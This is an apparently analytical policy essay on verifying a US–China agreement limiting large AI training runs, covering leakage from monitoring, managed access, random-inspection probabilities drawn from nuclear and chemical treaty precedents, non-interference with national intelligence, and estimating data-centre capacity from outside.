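Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. This aim has some support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong wants Chinese and American scientists to work out independent checks that protect weights and trade secrets.

Daley is more doubtful, because software that finds a forbidden run in monitoring data can also find other things there. He therefore proposes a requirement called filterability. The monitoring system must separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they see would not be enough. Testers would have to measure what each method reveals after repeated questions and in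 combination with other data. Daley thinks no one has yet proven that data-centre monitoring can meet this standard against a hostile state.

The evidence so far comes from small tasks. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six of them, but notes that this does not establish that disclosures could be filtered across a whole agreement. A separate study, *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), quantifies the leakage from a system in which an AI agent in a protected computing environment examines private material, such as a company's code, and answers an auditor's questions about it. The auditor receives signed results but never the code. A limit on questions keeps what a hostile auditor could extract to about 80 bits per session.

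If each session leaked 80 bits, about ten letters of text, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 billion sessions. Small secrets are much less safe, because seven yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from 128. An auditor who could choose the questions might discover which of a hundred data centres does military work. Even a perfect mathematical proof can reveal too much. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if the public claim describes a secret system too precisely, a reader could reconstruct the system from the claim.

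### How harmless reports add up

Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips reports its total use every month and carries out no run large enough to declare. Its reports for six months are 40, 41, 70, 71, 41 and 40 million chip-hours. A rival that compares them can see about 61 million extra chip-hours in the third and fourth months, though no single report reveals much. At the chip speed and rate of use in the earlier examples, those extra hours amount to about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. The rival has then learned the probable size and timing of a training run that the company had no duty to declare.

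If the company releases a new model in the ninth month, the rival can also estimate that the company needs about five months to turn a finished run into a product. The next rise in chip use would then help the rival predict the next release. Daley adds that outages could show how reliable a country's computing is, and that an analyst could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and chip shipments. The host also has to consider what a future AI system might find in old reports.

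Quarterly reports would hide this run almost completely, because the two totals would be 151 and 152 million chip-hours. Quarterly reporting would also give a secret run more time to finish. It might be better for the joint secretariat to receive monthly figures and tell the governments only whether the figures fit the chip inventory. Some of the secretariat's staff would come from the rival country, so it would need to delete old figures and let the host see who had read the data.

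Every such restriction leaves more doubt about compliance. Daley expects this doubt to lead to demands for more access, which would revive the original fear of spying.

### What to exchange, show and withhold

The two governments could sort information by how much damage a copy would do. The table gives one possible division.

| Information | Exchange routinely | Show on site, but do not remove | Withhold |
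|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Locations and operators of large civilian data centres | Floor plans and outside connections | Physical and network defences |
| Chips | Number and type at each site | Serial numbers and how the chips are connected | Secret keys and chip designs |
| Power | Whether use fits the declaration | Detailed readings | Weak points in the local grid |
| Logs | Whether records match declared runs | Size, time and launcher of each large job | Customers' requests and training data |
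| Evaluations | Agreed pass-or-fail results and serious incidents | Scores and a description of the method | Dangerous test questions and answers |
| Code | A hash | Passages needed to explain a discrepancy | Everything else |
| Weights | A hash | Nothing readable; a trusted machine runs any test | The weights |

India and Pakistan, though hostile neighbours, have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992 under an agreement not to attack them. A list of AI sites would also be a list of targets, so it would be safer to exchange with a similar promise.

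Serial numbers in a Chinese chip inventory could expose smuggled chips and help American investigators trace the suppliers. Feith told Congress in June 2026 that reports of smuggling and loopholes suggested vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. Beijing would have a reason to leave smuggled chips out of the inventory, even if it used them only for permitted work, and the inventory would then be incomplete from the start. The United States could promise not to use the inventory in export cases, giving up leads on smugglers in return for a more accurate count.

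Evaluations are difficult to share because they can also be used to improve models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test of a model's ability to conduct cyberattacks, which could help train that ability. Research on how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss incident reporting, risk management and the definition of dangerous behaviour. It acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the technical secrets anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

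Inspectors should not get more sensitive information just by asking for it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that the two sides agree in advance on how disclosure will increase after an anomaly, until the investigation can attribute it to a technical error or to malice. For example, a mismatch in the chip count might entitle inspectors to see serial numbers, and they would see job records only if the mismatch remained unexplained.

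### Managed access in the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for limiting what inspectors learn during a challenge inspection, which one member can demand when it suspects another of a violation. The host country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether particular listed chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

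Chemical companies had pressed for trade secret protections, according to Vaynman and Volpe. The US Senate added a condition that no sample collected in the United States could go to a laboratory abroad. This condition is a useful precedent for letting inspectors examine AI records without taking them away.

Under managed access to a data centre, the host could cover labels and screens while inspectors counted chips. A program that both sides had examined could search the logs and report only whether any run exceeded the threshold. This would work well for a limit on the size of runs, because the program would only have to check a number, but badly for a limit on automated research, because inspectors would probably need to see the code and messages that managed access is meant to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for such inspections have had little testing in a crisis, since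 no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

China would worry about what inspectors might leave behind as well as what they might see. Since January 2026, US rules have required certain chips sold to China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that this increased Chinese fears of tampering and back doors. An American sensor in a Chinese data centre would raise the same fears. One remedy is for inspectors to bring several identical devices and let the host randomly choose which to install and which to take apart.

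### Laws against handing data over

A company that cooperated with foreign inspectors could break its own country's laws. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. So a company could break these rules by letting a Chinese inspector read restricted chip designs in Texas without a licence. A rule issued in January 2025 would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

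China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. This ban might not cover treaty inspectors, but separate rules require a government security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad. The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", official information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. A Chinese regulator's notes on a data centre could qualify.

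AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) describes draft Chinese export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps, and would exempt technology that is already public. Sending an unreleased Chinese model to a testing centre in a third country might therefore need permission, which is another reason to test it in China and send only the result abroad.

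Both governments could write exceptions for inspections into their rules on sharing information. American export regulations already contain one for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In China, the decision would be mainly political. In *Nigel Cory Testimony*, given to a US congressional commission, Cory (2026) described Chinese data governance as a sustained strategy directed by the state. If that is right, China's leaders could allow a transfer that the rules would otherwise forbid. Companies would still want the exception in writing before they opened their records.

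### The quarrel over copied models

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. American accusations that Chinese companies do this without permission would make any exception for inspectors harder to defend in Congress. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood cited documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had issued in February. In its document, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Fudan University, the White House then alleged in a memorandum that foreign groups based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

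The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in connection with distillation. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. A headline in China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) accused Washington of distilling Chinese models itself. Accounts also differ on how much the copying matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

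Distillation requires a model's answers but not its weights, so a foreign evaluator who could question a model at length might help copy it. This adds little risk for a model that anyone can already use. The risk is greater for an unreleased model, because the evaluator would see answers that no customer had seen. A test of 10,000 questions would still be far smaller than the roughly 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged, though answers to carefully chosen questions can reveal more than answers to ordinary ones. Keeping the answers on site would reduce the risk further.

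Supporters of an agreement can reply that the alleged copying took place without inspectors. They might even propose a ban on unauthorised distillation as a benefit to Washington. But a laboratory that trained on Claude's answers could report the same chips, electricity and computation as one that used its own data. Inspectors would need to examine the training data to tell the two apart, and Chinese companies would have strong reasons to withhold it.

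## How many random inspections are enough

Every visit gives a rival some chance to learn secrets, so a host government will want few of them. Random selection makes a small number of visits more effective. If the host cannot tell which sites the inspectors will choose, it has to keep every site compliant, and a country that cheats at many sites will probably get caught at one. Random visits are much less likely to catch a violation at a single site.

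### Twenty visits among 200 data centres

Suppose a country declares N sites and breaks the agreement at D of them, and inspectors visit n different sites at random. If a visit to a violating site always exposes the violation, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only honest sites.

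With 200 declared sites and 20 visits, inspectors have about a 66 per cent chance of catching a country that cheats at ten sites. They would need 51 visits to raise this to 95 per cent. If the country cheats at only one site, 20 visits give inspectors a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and they would need 190 visits for a 95 per cent chance.

Sampling works better for the chips inside a site. Suppose a company has altered 1 per cent of the chips there so that they under-report their work. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The figure is almost the same whether the site holds 100,000 chips or a million, because it depends on the share of altered chips and the number of checks.

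A company could escape these checks by altering only ten chips in 100,000, but ten chips are too few for a large training run. At the speed used in earlier examples, even 1,000 chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A single site, however, can host an entire forbidden run.

### Missed violations, repeated rounds and large sites

Inspectors will sometimes visit a violating site and miss the violation. If this happens 30 per cent of the time, the chance of catching a country that cheats at ten sites falls from 66 to 52 per cent, and the chance of catching one that cheats at a single site falls from 10 to 7 per cent.

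More rounds of visits help if the evidence lasts. If inspectors draw 20 sites at random each year and never miss a violation at a site they visit, the chance of finding one violating site rises from 10 per cent after the first year to 41 per cent after five. But a training run may last only 90 days. If the inspectors spread their 20 visits over the year, the chance that they visit the violating site during the run is about 2.5 per cent. If the company cannot alter its logs, inspectors could still expose the run on a later visit, though by then the company would have its model. Repeated visits also do little against a method of concealment that works every time, such as a hidden room that no inspector enters.

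Inspectors can improve their odds by visiting large sites more often. Suppose 20 of the 200 sites have 100,000 chips each and the other 180 have 5,000 each. If inspectors visit ten of each, they have a 50 per cent chance of finding a violation at a single large site and about a 6 per cent chance at a single small one. It makes sense to accept the lower chance at small sites because each would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

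The small sites still need some visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places could carry out a large training run together. If a country linked 20 of the small sites, it would have as many chips as at one large site. Each part of the run would be less conspicuous, but inspectors would have more places to find it, and ten random visits to small sites would have about a 70 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the 20.

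### When the risk of getting caught deters

Inspectors can prevent violations that they would probably have missed. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it, and let p now stand for the chance of getting caught. On average, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L. The government does better by complying when:

p > G / (G + L)

If a secret run is worth 30 and the penalty for getting caught is 70, the chance of detection must exceed 30 per cent to deter it. Twenty visits among 200 sites would deter a violation that needed four sites, because the chance of detection would be about 35 per cent. To deter a violation at one site, inspectors would have to make 61 visits, or the penalty would have to exceed 270.

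Deterrence fails when the gain from cheating is large enough. If a government expected a secret run to bring lasting dominance, and valued that at 20 times the penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 95 per cent. Inspectors would then need to visit at least 191 of the 200 sites, so random selection would spare them at most nine visits. The formula also assumes that detection leads to a penalty. If the other government would hesitate to act on what its inspectors found, L is smaller than it appears from the treaty.

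Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition and then adds false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country 10 per cent of the time, and each false accusation lowers that country's payoff by 20, an honest country loses 2 on average. The required chance of detection in the example therefore rises from 30 to 32 per cent.

False alarms hurt both sides, so inspectors who believed the host was honest would prefer not to check, and the host could then cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspectors can avoid this by announcing that they will always check, with a stated false-alarm rate, provided the host believes they will do so.

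### Why both sides randomise

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking a rule. Research on these games grew out of arms-control studies in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

Avenhaus explains the basic idea with ticket inspectors on public transport. Checking everyone makes everyone pay but wastes money on most of the checks, while checking nobody means that nobody pays. Neither policy is stable, so each side has to act unpredictably. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they check 5 per cent. If each check costs €1.50, 2.5 per cent of passengers travel without paying.

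Munich's fare inspection figures roughly fitted the formula for how often to check, but a newspaper reported in 1997 that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A government watching visa applications and flight plans would have much better warning of an inspection than the fare dodgers did.

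Inspectors also have to decide when to use a limited number of visits, a problem that the mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed in 1962. Suppose they have one visit left for the last two months of the year, and the host sees every visit. The host gains one point if it cheats undetected and loses one if it cheats in a month when they visit. If the inspectors choose the month by tossing a coin, the host can wait and cheat safely in the second month if they visit in the first, which gains it half a point on average. The inspectors do better by visiting in the first month with a probability of only one in three, because an unused visit still deters cheating in the second. This cuts the host's average gain to a third of a point.

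### Three visits or seven

The best-known argument over an inspection quota concerned a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces that figure to the idea of sampling 20 per cent of unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three visits, and for a time refused any.

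In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he accepted an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, said he had mentioned eight to ten. Dean had held the conversations without an interpreter, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*, and Burr and Montford write that Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Khrushchev withdrew his offer in July. The treaty the two countries signed in August did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

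The sampling formula shows that the two positions were close. Visiting 20 sites as a 20 per cent sample implies about 100 unidentified events a year.

| Visits a year | Chance of finding one secret test | Chance of finding at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events first, so the true chances were probably higher. Even so, the arithmetic gives no reason to call seven visits adequate and three useless. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. American officials had thought eight to ten visits were enough to deter cheating. Khrushchev worried more about what inspectors would learn, and later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

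### Quotas and notice in later treaties

The INF Treaty gave each side a falling quota of short-notice inspections, in addition to resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna. The text published by the Reagan Library (1987) allows 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Before the quota inspections began, each side could inspect nearly all the other's listed bases and support sites to check the initial declaration. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 230 on-site inspections in the first year. The quota inspections therefore started from a list that inspectors had already checked, and an AI agreement would need a similar first count of chips.

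Inspectors had to give at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival, but they named the site only 4 to 24 hours after landing. The notice had to include the airport, and the treaty required the team to use the one nearest the site, so if a team was bound for Irkutsk rather than Moscow, Soviet officials knew the site was in the east. Within an hour of learning the site, the host had to stop moving missiles and related equipment out of it.

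New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 visits a year, compared with 28 short-notice visits under START I. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each visit covered more and that Russia had far fewer sites left to inspect. It had about 35, so 18 visits could reach about half of them in a year, but would reach only 9 per cent of 200 data centres. An AI treaty that copied the quota without considering the number of sites would be much weaker.

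Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START negotiations, told senators that inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*). By October 2012, with about a third of the treaty year left, the Americans had made 14 of their 18 inspections and the Russians 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. That left four American and six Russian inspections that could still deter cheating.

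An inspection quota only works if the host keeps admitting inspectors. New START inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

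Nuclear safeguards offer a better model for checking activity that changes from day to day. At some plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA uses short-notice random inspections. The operator regularly records its receipts and shipments in an electronic "mailbox", where it cannot later change the entries, and keeps the items on site for an agreed time. Inspectors then compare the items with the entries. The operator therefore has to record what it received and shipped before it knows whether anyone will check. At centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, inspectors can reach the machines within two hours of asking.

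| Arrangement | Visits allowed | Notice | Where inspectors can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 20 a year, then 15, then 10 | 16 hours before arrival; site named 4 to 24 hours after it | Declared and former missile sites |
| New START | 18 a year | 32 hours before arrival | Declared bases and other facilities |
| IAEA unannounced access to centrifuge plants | Typically 4 to 12 a year per plant | Access within 2 hours | Declared plants |
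| Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection | No fixed annual quota | 12 hours before arrival | Any site in a member country |

The notice an AI agreement could allow depends on what inspectors want to find. To hide 20,000 chips, a company would have to remove about 2,500 eight-chip servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms, and would struggle to do so in 16 hours without leaving traces. But it could stop a forbidden training run in seconds and delete the files soon afterwards. Missile-treaty notice periods would therefore be short enough for counting hardware. To check how the hardware had been used, inspectors would need something like the IAEA's mailbox, with companies submitting hashes of their logs every day.

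The host may also suspect that the inspectors are choosing sites that interest their intelligence service instead of choosing at random. The inspecting government could commit to a list of random numbers by giving the host a hash of the list at the start of the year. At the end of the year it would reveal the list, and the host could confirm that the numbers had determined the visits.

### What inspectors would check on arrival

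*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists things inspectors could examine at a data centre, including chip identifiers, activity logs and signs of tampering. A short visit could focus on four items.

| Item | What inspectors would do | How a host might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers | Compare a random sample with the inventory | Hide chips elsewhere or copy labels |
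| Cabling | Trace connections between groups of chips and to the outside | Reconnect cables after the visit |
| Seals on monitors | Check each seal's number and look for damage | Replace a seal or bypass the monitor |
| Logs | Select jobs at random and compare them with other records | Invent records or leave some out |

Inspectors should sample both the inventory and the floor. If they draw 300 serial numbers from the inventory and ask to see those chips, they may discover that some are missing. To find chips that the company never declared, they have to pick places on the floor at random and check whether the chips there are in the inventory. At two minutes a chip, a team of ten could check 300 in an hour. Reading serial numbers through the host's software would be faster, but the team would still need to open some servers to confirm that the software reports the numbers correctly.

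Inspectors can tell what a group of chips is able to do from its cabling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to anything outside. The slow links could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors can confirm this limit by following the cables and checking the network equipment, without seeing any code. They would then seal the unused ports so that the company could not add faster links after they leave.

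The IAEA's seals for nuclear material have unique identifiers and show signs of tampering. With similar seals on network taps and power sensors, inspectors could tell whether anyone had opened the equipment since the last visit. A broken seal would justify examining the records from that period more closely, though it would not prove cheating, since a technician may have damaged it.

Inspectors should select job records from the logs with probability proportional to the chip-hours each job used. Suppose a forbidden run uses 20 per cent of a site's computing but appears as one record among 10,000. Ten records chosen with equal probability would almost certainly miss it, while ten draws weighted by chip-hours would have about an 89 per cent chance of including it. A company could split the run into many small jobs, but together they would still account for 20 per cent of the chip-hours, so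 inspectors would be just as likely to draw one of them. Inspectors would then have to recognise that job as part of a larger run, perhaps by having trusted machines repeat some of the work.

If a company left a run out of its logs, no sample of the records would contain it. Inspectors could look for unexplained chip-hours by testing chips reported as idle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with undeclared work may fail to answer in time. The inspector learns only whether the chip is in use. The host could pause the secret work during a visit, so the challenges would have to continue at random times between visits.

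### Sites missing from the list

Random visits to declared sites cannot find an undeclared one. Inspectors would also need a right to visit other places when intelligence gives them reason for suspicion.

Even treaties that allow visits to suspicious sites have sometimes limited those visits to places on a list. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* refers to "suspect-site inspections", but START I restricted these to plants that the two sides had listed beforehand.

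The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further. It allows challenge inspections anywhere in a member country, and the host has no right to refuse them. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team arrives, and must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival. The inspection is carried out under managed access and may last up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.

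Several rules discourage abuse. The accuser must name the suspected violation and the evidence for it. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the convention's Executive Council vote, within 12 hours of receiving the request, to stop it as frivolous or abusive. The council can also consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request.

The United States and China could not copy the vote directly, because a council with equal numbers from each side could deadlock. If a deadlock blocked the visit, the host would have the kind of veto that the Soviet Union demanded in the early test-ban talks. Each government could instead have a few challenge visits a year, perhaps four, that the other cannot block. A government that used one on a baseless suspicion would have fewer left for a well-founded one. The limit would also reassure a host that feared constant searches of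 its military laboratories.

The right may have deterred some violations even though no member used it in the first 25 years, but governments also had reasons not to use it. A government that requests an inspection and finds nothing loses credibility and may face a challenge in return. It may also have to reveal how it learned of the site. American and Chinese officials would face the same pressures, so an AI agreement should make challenge visits routine enough that requesting one does not itself cause a diplomatic crisis. For instance, each government could agree to carry out one practice challenge a year at a civilian site, with the usual notice and a full inspection team.

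## Intelligence gathering and the promise not to interfere with it

A government has to know about a suspicious site before it can ask to visit, and it usually finds out from its own intelligence services. Arms-control treaties call the methods a state uses to watch another from outside "national technical means". *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists satellites that count missiles and radars that detect missile tests as examples. It notes that the first few US-Soviet nuclear treaties had no other form of verification, which suggests that states are fairly open to this one. The watched country hands over no information and promises only not to interfere with the monitoring.

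### What the nuclear treaties protected

The United States and the Soviet Union made this promise in two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The ABM text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library bars each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or using "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting such surveillance. In 1960, by contrast, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and imprisoned its pilot.

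The ban on concealment still allowed some things that blocked the view. Under the SALT I text, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), neither side had to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard could keep the roof over its submarine hall. New covers were more contentious. In the 1970s American crews put large weather shelters over missile silos they were modernising. Soviet officials objected, and in 1977 the United States cut the shelters to about half their size.

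Such a rule helps because it makes concealment easier to spot. Suppose a country's companies cover the cooling equipment at 60 large data centres for ordinary reasons such as noise. If the government covers one more to hide a violation, a rival who picks a covered site at random has a 1 in 61 chance of finding it. If the rule reduces the number of sites covered for ordinary reasons to four, the chance rises to 1 in 5, and the rival can investigate all five sites.

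The ban caused a long dispute over missile tests. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration to its engineers, and American antennas could pick up the Soviet signals. Analysts used them to work out how large the missiles were and how many warheads they could carry. During the 1970s Soviet engineers began to encrypt some of this data. The SALT II treaty, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification. American officials could not easily say which signals they needed without revealing which ones they could read. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule, and START I largely banned such encryption in 1991. An AI agreement could not ban encryption, because every data centre needs it for ordinary security. It would instead have to list the information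 that each side must leave visible.

The INF Treaty of 1987 dropped the word "deliberate" from the ban on concealment, so an accuser no longer had to show intent. It exempted shelters that protected missiles during normal operations. It also required each side to make some missiles visible to satellites on request, because American officials worried that Soviet forces might hide banned SS-20s in the garages of the permitted SS-25s. According to the text from the Reagan Library, each side could make six requests a year to see the other's bases for long-range mobile missiles. Within six hours of a request, the host had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at one base and move the missiles into the open, where they stayed until 12 hours after the request. The right lasted for three years at most.

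New START retained the promises on interference and concealment, and again exempted ordinary shelters. The United States and China have never had a bilateral arms treaty of this kind. Both have signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which contains similar language, but neither has ratified it.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies these promises to AI. This draft agreement from MIRI would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards systems that far surpass people. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the earlier examples. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Models that exist when the agreement starts could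 be trained further with at most 10²³ operations. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

Every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to register these clusters and must update the register every 90 days. The United States and China form the initial executive council, and each can veto the decisions of a technical body that coordinates the monitoring. That body must protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site.

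The draft borrows its clause on non-interference from the ABM Treaty. Each country uses its existing intelligence services to run its own verification effort, because Scher and colleagues expect that neither country would rely on an international body alone. They also suggest that some governments could share records of chip use the way START I parties shared missile test data. That treaty required each side to give the other almost all its flight data, along with any equipment and format details needed to read it.

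Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. Its low thresholds would also make the intelligence task much harder than Daley's duty to declare very large runs would. This table shows which methods they think would help a foreign government find clusters of different sizes. They rate supply-chain records as very useful for every size.

| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations at full speed | Other intelligence rated very useful | Target for registration |
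|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellites, power use, whistleblowers | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Satellites, power use, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Black-market monitoring, whistleblowers | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Black-market monitoring, whistleblowers | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Black-market monitoring, whistleblowers | Year 2 |

Satellites are somewhat useful at 1,000 chips but useless at 100, so a non-interference promise that protected only satellites would help much more in verifying a threshold of 10²⁶ than one of 10²⁴.

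### What a state can learn from outside

Wasil and colleagues describe five methods that need no permission from the country under suspicion. The first is remote sensing. Commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across, including cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect heat from chips. Researchers at the Open Nuclear Network have used commercial images to find new tunnels at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. A state might still disguise a data centre or divide its chips among smaller sites.

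Electricity is a second source of evidence, since large data centres need substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors investigate unusual power use even at aluminium smelters, which use a comparable amount of electricity. Economists have similarly compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth to check for exaggeration.

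Customs records can reveal when a region's chip imports surge beyond what its declared data centres need. The US programme Blue Lantern already checks some arms exports before and after shipment to confirm who has them. Banks can also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which a bank's report of a suspicious transaction exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Washington would learn little from either method about Chinese-made chips that a Chinese company bought in yuan, because the sale would involve no border crossing or American bank.

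Insiders may know about a project that can't be detected from abroad. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular interviews with employees, because a government may prevent employees from contacting anyone on their own.

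Scher and colleagues propose protecting anyone who in good faith gives the technical body or a member government credible evidence of a violation. Employers could not fire them for it, governments could not prosecute them, and confidentiality contracts would not bind them. Other members would offer them and their families asylum. The draft leaves out cash rewards because they might look like paying citizens to betray their country. Many Chinese and American officials would probably see the other protections as encouraging betrayal too. Without new laws, either country could charge an engineer with espionage for telling the other's embassy about a secret cluster.

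### Finding and measuring data centres

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that outsiders can find most very large data centres but measure them only approximately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* draws on a public database from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images with building permits and company announcements. The paper concludes that the images provide an independent check on what companies publish, and recommends them as one of several methods for monitoring an AI agreement.

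Suppose satellite images show that a site has enough cooling for 140 megawatts. An H100 uses 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling might double that, so the site could hold about 100,000 of them. If the site instead held newer chips that did twice as much work per watt, it would have the computing power of 200,000 H100s, though its cooling equipment would look much the same. An agreement that limited electricity rather than computation would be easier to check from space, but it would favor the country with more efficient chips.

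Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps data centres across China. Strider sells intelligence to companies, and SCSP is an American non-profit that promotes US competitiveness. Strider put the total capacity at 750 exaflops (750 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), more than double the Chinese government's target for 2025. If the figure counts the same kind of operation as the earlier examples, it equals the capacity of about 750,000 chips. The map shows how much an outsider can learn about sites that their owners advertise or operate openly, but it provides little evidence about how many secret sites a similar search would miss.

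Even an accurate map does not show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch therefore has to estimate each developer's share and publishes ranges, even for American companies that disclose a lot.

WireScreen, an American business-intelligence firm, found the same problem in Chinese military procurement records. One military unit had arranged to buy 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) of computing time from a commercial provider. The chips could stay in a civilian data centre while the armed forces sent their work over a network, so customs officers had no shipment to stop.

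### Counting chips and estimating what is missing

If satellites miss a site, the chips inside it may still leave a gap in the accounts:

missing chips = chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − chips declared

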